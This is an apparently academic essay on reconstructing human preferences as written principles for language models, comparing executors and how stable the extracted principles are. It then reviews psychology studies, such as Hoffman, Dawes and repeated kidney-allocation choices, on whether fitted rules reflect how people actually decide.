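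Refinement raised the majority vote's accuracy by 3.9 percentage points and the judge's by 1.0, which nearly closed the gap between them. Rewriting, not just filtering, seems to have contributed, since majority votes among 12 rewritten principles were more accurate than those among 12 that had passed the filter unchanged.

But the judge and the majority vote still differ in 21.6% of pairs. Agreement between models also changed little. Their votes matched 73.0% of the time, up from 72.2%, a change well within the margin of error. Agreement on whether a principle applied fell from 82.8% to 80.9%. Clifford and colleagues attribute this fall largely to GPT-5.4-nano, which may have struggled with the longer, more complex wording.

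The exceptions may also have moved part of the combining rule into the principles. For example, one refined principle favours accurate, practical instructions, but puts accuracy first if correctness is the main concern. This priority order within a single principle leaves less for the executor to decide and more for the annotator, who must work out what the main concern is.

This procedure selects and rewrites principles to match people's choices, but it doesn't reward wording that different models interpret in the same way. He et al. optimised directly for consistent interpretation. They had one model judge cases under twelve different reading instructions, and another rewrite the rule until the verdicts differed less. The new rules also improved agreement among the five other models. But consistent application doesn't make a rule a good explanation of people's choices. For example, every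 model can apply "choose the answer with more words" in the same way, whether or not it explains those choices. A procedure for reconstructing preferences would need to reward rules both for matching people's choices and for producing consistent verdicts.

### The same choices, different principles

Changing the models can also change which principles appear, as in the two constitutions from the first section that scored 65.7% and 66.0%. Clifford and colleagues extracted both from PRISM by the original method, one with DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and the other with GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek's list favours answers that focus on relationships or include personal fulfilment as a goal, while GPT-4o-mini's favours answers that invite the user to say more or suggest regular maintenance.

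The researchers chose this pair because the scores matched, but a language-model judge assigned those scores. In their full results, whether the scores match depends on the executor.

| Executor | DeepSeek's list | GPT-4o-mini's list |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Majority vote | 65.2% | 60.8% |
| Priority order | 61.0% | 57.8% |
| Decision tree | 64.0% | 52.2% |

GPT-4o-mini's list does worse under every transparent executor. If both lists explained the choices equally well, we would expect them to score about the same under a majority vote, as they do with the judge. With only 400 pairs, some of the gap could be chance, but the judge may also have made up for a weaker list. The example is therefore better evidence that a judge can reach the same score with different lists than that both lists explain the choices equally well.

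The selection method changes the list even when the models and candidates stay the same. Ranking principles separately produced many near-duplicates, while building up a majority vote produced more varied lists. Both methods' lists were about equally accurate on new pairs. Henneking and Beger had a related problem when proposing principles, and had to draft a large number to get stable results.

This is unsurprising for choices between two long texts. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that options usually differ in many ways at once, so it is generally unclear which differences mattered. Each discoverer can pick different ones and still describe the pair correctly.

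Other methods look more stable. Movva and colleagues found closely matching features when they repeated their search with a new random seed, although they reported only five matched examples and no overall match rate. Using few features may have helped. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) applied the same kind of network, with only 15 features, to a reasoning model's internal activity. On average, 93% of its features matched between runs with different seeds, compared with about 30% reported for large networks.

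Researchers decide how many features the network has, and this number affects how many interpretable features they find. On Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found 24 distinct, interpretable features with a 32-feature network and 72 with a 128-feature network. Across their seven datasets, the larger networks predicted choices no better on average. The choice data therefore gave no reason to prefer either list, and the researchers settled on 32 because it balanced coverage against readability.

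### How much of the disagreement is noise

Clifford and colleagues mostly treat disagreement between executors as a sign that a constitution is incomplete, but it may also reflect weak principles and noisy choices. Low accuracy, whatever its cause, leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Two executors that are each correct on about 95% of pairs must agree on at least 90%, while two that are each correct on about 65% could agree on as few as 30%.

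Suppose people's recorded choices depart at random from their real preferences in 30% of pairs. A rule that matched their real preferences in a share *m* of pairs would then have an accuracy of

0.7*m* + 0.3(1 − *m*).

With the refined principles, the judge's 65.5% implies an *m* of about 0.89, and the majority vote's 64.6% implies about 0.87. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 78% of pairs, almost exactly the rate Clifford and colleagues observed. For the original principles, the same calculation gives 69%, slightly below the observed 73.4%. On these assumptions, the judge and the majority vote could be two imperfect versions of the same rule, and refinement could have raised their agreement just by making both more accurate.

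Nobody has measured the 30% for these datasets, and the result depends on it. At 20%, with the refined principles, the two executors would agree only 63% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated, so they would have to share many mistakes. Still, high noise is plausible. In a synthetic food dataset used in *VISTA* (2026), simulated users choose so noisily that a method given their true tastes could predict only 66% of their choices. The reward model that Movva and colleagues trained to estimate the best achievable result scored 0.766 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

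Noise in people's choices cannot directly make two executors disagree, because neither is given those choices when it applies the constitution. It can do so indirectly, by adding poor principles to the constitution during training. The pairs that people find hardest may also be the ones on which executors differ. In either case, the constitution has failed to settle the choice, but this matters less if people would not choose consistently either.

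*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) recommends that, before interpreting a judge's errors, researchers separate the pairs on which human raters were unanimous from those on which they split. Researchers could do this with AlpacaEval, where four people judged each pair. If the judge and the majority vote differed mainly on the split pairs, noise or close calls would be a good explanation. If they differed just as often on the unanimous pairs, the constitution would be leaving out something people agree on.

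## Studies that compare inferred rules with how people decide

A dataset of choices rarely shows how the annotators reached them. Psychologists who study a person directly can ask her the same question again, time her answers, record which facts she looks at and ask for her reasons. This evidence lets them test whether a rule that predicts her choices is the rule she used, which neither a proof nor a finished dataset can settle.

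### Formulas that predict a judge

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, studied how clinicians turn a patient's test scores into a judgment. He modelled the judgment J as a weighted sum of the scores,

J = *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*x*ₖ,

and chose the weights that made the sum correlate as closely as possible with each judge's actual ratings.

In one of Hoffman's examples, two judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each, then rated the same people again several days later. The best weighted sum of the information had a correlation of 0.95 with Judge 15's ratings and 0.83 with Judge 18's. Neither judge was fully consistent, since their first and second ratings correlated at only 0.88 and 0.84, respectively. With this inconsistency corrected for, the weighted sum explained virtually all of the predictable variation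 in Judge 15's ratings and 82% of it in Judge 18's.

Hoffman argued that a formula could predict a judge's ratings perfectly without describing how she thinks. If her ratings equal *x* + *y*, they also equal √(*x*² + *y*² + 2*xy*) whenever the sum isn't negative, so her ratings can't show which of the two she computed. He compared this to calcite and aragonite, minerals with the same chemical formula but different crystal structures. Mineralogists call calcite a *paramorph* of aragonite, so Hoffman called such a formula a *paramorphic* representation of the judge.

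A fitted formula can even give weight to information the judge never saw. Suppose her judgments correlate 0.4 with one score and 0 with a second, and the two scores correlate 0.707 with each other. The best-fitting weights are then 0.8 and −0.57, whether or not she saw the second score. Hoffman corrects for this by multiplying each weight by the correlation between that score and the judgment, then dividing by the share of variation that the whole formula explains. The resulting *relative weights* are 1 and 0. But this works only if the analyst has included the information the judge used.

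Hoffman also tested a more complicated method that one psychologist reported using. Psychologist D, who rated people's sociability from eight personality scales, said that some scales mattered mainly when the scores were extreme and that D considered others in pairs. Hoffman built a formula with these features. Its correlation with D's ratings was 0.88, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum. Hoffman wondered whether people like to think they are more complex than they are, though he admitted that this was a sample of one.

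### Why weighted sums fit so well

D may have described himself correctly. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reported simulations in which weighted sums closely approximated many rules that are not sums. In all of these rules, a higher score on a criterion never counted against an option, whatever its other scores were.

A weighted sum approximates a rule with separate cut-offs better when the scores contain random errors. Suppose a university admits applicants only if their test score and their grades each exceed a cut-off. On a graph of the two scores, the admitted applicants fill a region with a square corner. If the scores contain random errors, the best boundary between good and bad applicants becomes a curve, and with enough error it is almost a straight line, like the boundary of a weighted sum with a cut-off.

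Dawes also describes a 1961 experiment in which researchers gave each ellipse the value *ij* + *jk* + *ik*, where *i*, *j* and *k* measured its size, eccentricity and greyness. Every term in this formula is a product, yet an equally weighted sum of the three measurements had a correlation of 0.97 with the values. A weighted sum could therefore have fitted D's ratings well even if he combined the scales exactly as he said. Hoffman's complex formula may have done slightly worse only because it was an imperfect translation of D's description.

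The exact weights often make little difference either. Researchers had found that a formula fitted to an expert's judgments usually predicts the real outcome better than the expert does. Dawes first thought the formula captured the expert's knowledge and left out the effects of fatigue or boredom. Then he asked an assistant to replace the weights with random numbers, keeping only the direction in which each criterion should count. Dawes's 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reprints the average correlations with the true outcome that he and Corrigan had published in 1974.

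| Task | Judges | Weights fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The random column averages the results of 10,000 formulas for each task. The table compares predictions with outcomes, so it doesn't show how well random weights would reproduce the judges' decisions. But Dawes's explanation, that different positive weights give similar totals, applies to those decisions too. For example, for two uncorrelated criteria, *x* + 2*y* and 2*x* + *y* have a correlation of 0.80.

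If the scores are normally distributed, two people with these weights would make the same choice in about 80% of random pairs, although they have opposite priorities. If the criteria have a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 88%, so only about 24 of every 200 comparisons can distinguish the two people. Dawes uses the term *flat maximum* for cases where the fit barely changes as the weights move away from the best ones. He estimates that it takes 15 or 20 observations per criterion before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights.

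### Telling ranking from weighing

Researchers need questions on which take-the-best and weighing all the information give different answers to tell which strategy someone uses. *Diagnostic task selection for strategy classification in judgment and decision making*, a 2011 paper, proposes a procedure for choosing these questions.

In *Neural Signatures of Rational and Heuristic Choice Strategies*, weighted adding matched 80% of participants' choices and take-the-best matched 71%. But the two strategies made opposite predictions in only 39% of trials, and in those trials weighted adding matched 60% of choices and take-the-best 40%. In the remaining trials, which can't be used to tell the strategies apart, both must have matched more than 90% of choices.

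Researchers then need a way to classify each person. *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions* considers three strategies: take-the-best, weighted adding and adding with equal weights. The method in *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions* assumes that each person follows one strategy throughout and slips with a constant probability ε. If a strategy matches *k* of her *n* choices, the probability of those choices is

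(1 − ε)^*k* × ε^(*n* − *k*),

which is highest when ε is the share of choices that don't match. Suppose take-the-best matches 34 of 40 choices and weighted adding matches 30. The best values of ε are 0.15 and 0.25, and the choices are about 270 times as probable under take-the-best. If even the best strategy has an ε of 0.40 or more, the researchers classify the person as guessing, and if two strategies fit equally well, they leave her unclassified.

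The method can identify only the strategies on its list. A study of 56 preschoolers, *Children's Neglect of Probabilities in Decision Making with and without Feedback*, used a similar method. It classified none of the children as ranking or weighing and put 35 (62.5%) in the random category. Some of those 35 may have followed a rule the researchers hadn't thought of.

Adults making political choices look more orderly. Banavar and Bansak asked people to choose between immigrants to admit, candidates in a Senate primary and climate policies, with 30 choices in each area. When the two options differed on every attribute, the model classified 54% of people as using take-the-best and 30% as weighing the attributes. When some attributes could be equal, the figures were 45% and 40%. Most of the rest counted the attributes in each option's favour. The researchers randomly assigned people to the two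 formats, so the difference must come from the format and not from what people value.

The most likely strategy differed across the three areas for 67% to 76% of participants, depending on the format. Banavar and Bansak conclude that people adapt their strategy to the subject, but some of this switching could be classification error, since each label is based on 30 choices. The share who take the best is also uncertain. Each attribute had only two values, so some people who weigh everything, like Ann, make the same choices as someone who takes the best.

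Records of what people look at could help with such cases. In a typical experiment, a computer hides each fact until the participant opens it. Someone using take-the-best can stop at the first attribute on which the options differ, while someone who weighs everything must open every fact. *Identifying decision strategies* (Riedl, Brandstätter and Roithmayr, 2008) describes 13 strategies by nine characteristics and uses both a person's choices and their search to detect which one they follow.

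Choices and search data don't always agree about how people decide. Participants in the *Neural Signatures* experiment opened 4.7 of the six available facts on average, and those whose choices looked more like weighing did not open significantly more. The correlation was 0.28, and the sample was too small to rule out a real link. Opening a fact was also free and easy, so people may have looked at facts they did not use, according to the paper. Search data are more informative when someone opens very few facts, because she can't have weighed facts she never opened.

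### The same kidney question again and again

All these methods assume that a person's strategy and priorities stay the same while she answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by repeatedly asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients could differ in the years of life they would gain, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity.

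Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order to make the repeats harder to recognise. Of the 82 people who signed up, 52 answered at least 300 questions, and the results cover only them.

Boerstler and colleagues measured stability on each pair as the share of a participant's answers that went to the patient she chose more often. Average stability was at least 99% on three easy pairs, where almost everyone agreed, and 86–88% on three hard pairs. Someone who answered a pair 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59%, so even the answers on hard pairs were far from random. Still, only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. In the smaller study, with 19 people and different features, stability on the pairs meant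 to be hard was 90–95%.

Answers to one hard pair split 53% to 47%. Two participants picked at random would disagree about it half the time, but one participant asked twice would contradict herself no more than about a quarter of the time. Much of the split was therefore lasting disagreement between participants, by the comparison of repeats described earlier.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the same pair, answers that went against a participant's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others. Boerstler and colleagues suspected instead that participants changed their answers when the choice was close, so they fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's answers and compared the two patients' totals. On the hard pairs, participants answered more consistently when the totals were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. Part of this correlation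 may arise because the repeated answers also helped to determine the weights, so inconsistent answers to a pair brought its fitted totals closer together.

If close calls are the cause, the most informative questions get the least reliable answers, as with Kate's finely graded scores. Boerstler and colleagues add that a person indifferent between two patients may pick either without changing her strategy.

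The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients.

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80% |
| Different people, all sessions | 73% |
| Simulated person with a fixed priority order, different sessions | 89% |

In the larger study, random forests, which combine many decision trees, reached 80% accuracy for real participants and 89% for a perfectly consistent simulated person. The simulated person's figure is below 100% because 60 answers are too few to determine the rule. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between the two figures as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. But random slips by the real participants could also explain some or all of the gap, because the simulated person made none.

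The researchers were surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others. The comparison probably understates the difference, because the models of different people used up to ten times as much data and so contained less error. The samples were also small and mostly American, and the answers did not affect anyone's health. Doctors or patients might be more consistent, or might be inconsistent for other reasons.

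*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) could help separate slips from changes of mind. Its participants saw the same six kidney questions twice in each of five sessions. If someone contradicts herself as often within a session as between sessions, slips are the more likely cause. After the last session, participants scored and ranked the eight features and described their strategy in their own words.

### Asking people for their reasons

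Such descriptions could distinguish rules like Ann's and Ben's, which lead to the same choices. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with 20 people about kidney decisions. In difficult cases, some participants gave points to each patient's features, while others relied on one prominent feature.

The interviews also revealed that one participant valued expected working hours as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. A formula fitted to this person's choices might correctly give working hours a positive weight, but it would mislead an analyst about how they would judge a patient who is healthy but retired after the transplant.

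Asking for reasons can also change the preference. While reasoning about a feature, four participants changed their minds about whether it was relevant. Two of them changed their minds about dependants when the interviewer asked them to explain. Four participants said they needed more information, which might alter their judgment. In such cases, the interviewer may be recording a preference that the person formed during the interview.

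People may also be wrong about their reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and give a plausible explanation instead. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it.

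Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that such experiments may ask participants about things they could not know. A shopper who sees one arrangement can't compare her choice with the one she would have made under another. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the accuracy of people's reports depends on how and when researchers ask for them. People who think aloud can often report what they are attending to, but asking them later why they chose something encourages them to work out an explanation.

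Hoffman asked judges to divide 100 points among the pieces of information they had used, then compared these stated weights with the relative weights from a formula fitted to each judge's ratings. Judge 18's stated weights closely matched the fitted ones. Judge 15's differed clearly on three of the nine pieces of information, even though the formula predicted Judge 15's ratings almost perfectly. Psychologist D's fitted weights reproduced his ratings better than his stated weights did.

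A mismatch between a judge's stated weights and the weights fitted to their ratings is weaker evidence of misreporting than it seems. The fitting procedure picks the weights that best reproduce the ratings, so the stated weights can't fit the same data better. And if very different weights fit almost equally well, the fitted weights are a poor standard for judging the stated ones. A fairer test would compare how well both sets of weights predict new ratings.

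Researchers can also use stated reasons to decide which models to fit. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) uses interviews about kidney allocation to build five simulated decision-makers with different rules, and generates 1,000 comparisons from each. Its model learns an *editing function* for each feature, which describes how the person transforms that feature before comparing the patients. For example, someone might care whether a patient has dependants but not how many.

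On both simulated and real choices, this model was at least as accurate as the alternatives, including logistic models and decision trees. The rules that real participants use are unknown, so an editing function can't be checked against them. When a simpler model predicts equally well, the reasons to prefer the editing function are the interviews and its psychological plausibility.

The kidney experiments also give participants a short list of features, so participants only have to combine them. Dawes argues that people are much better at choosing what to look at than at combining it. Someone comparing two long answers from a language model has to notice the relevant differences first. Experiments with listed features can therefore show how that person might combine accuracy and brevity, but not whether they would have noticed either.
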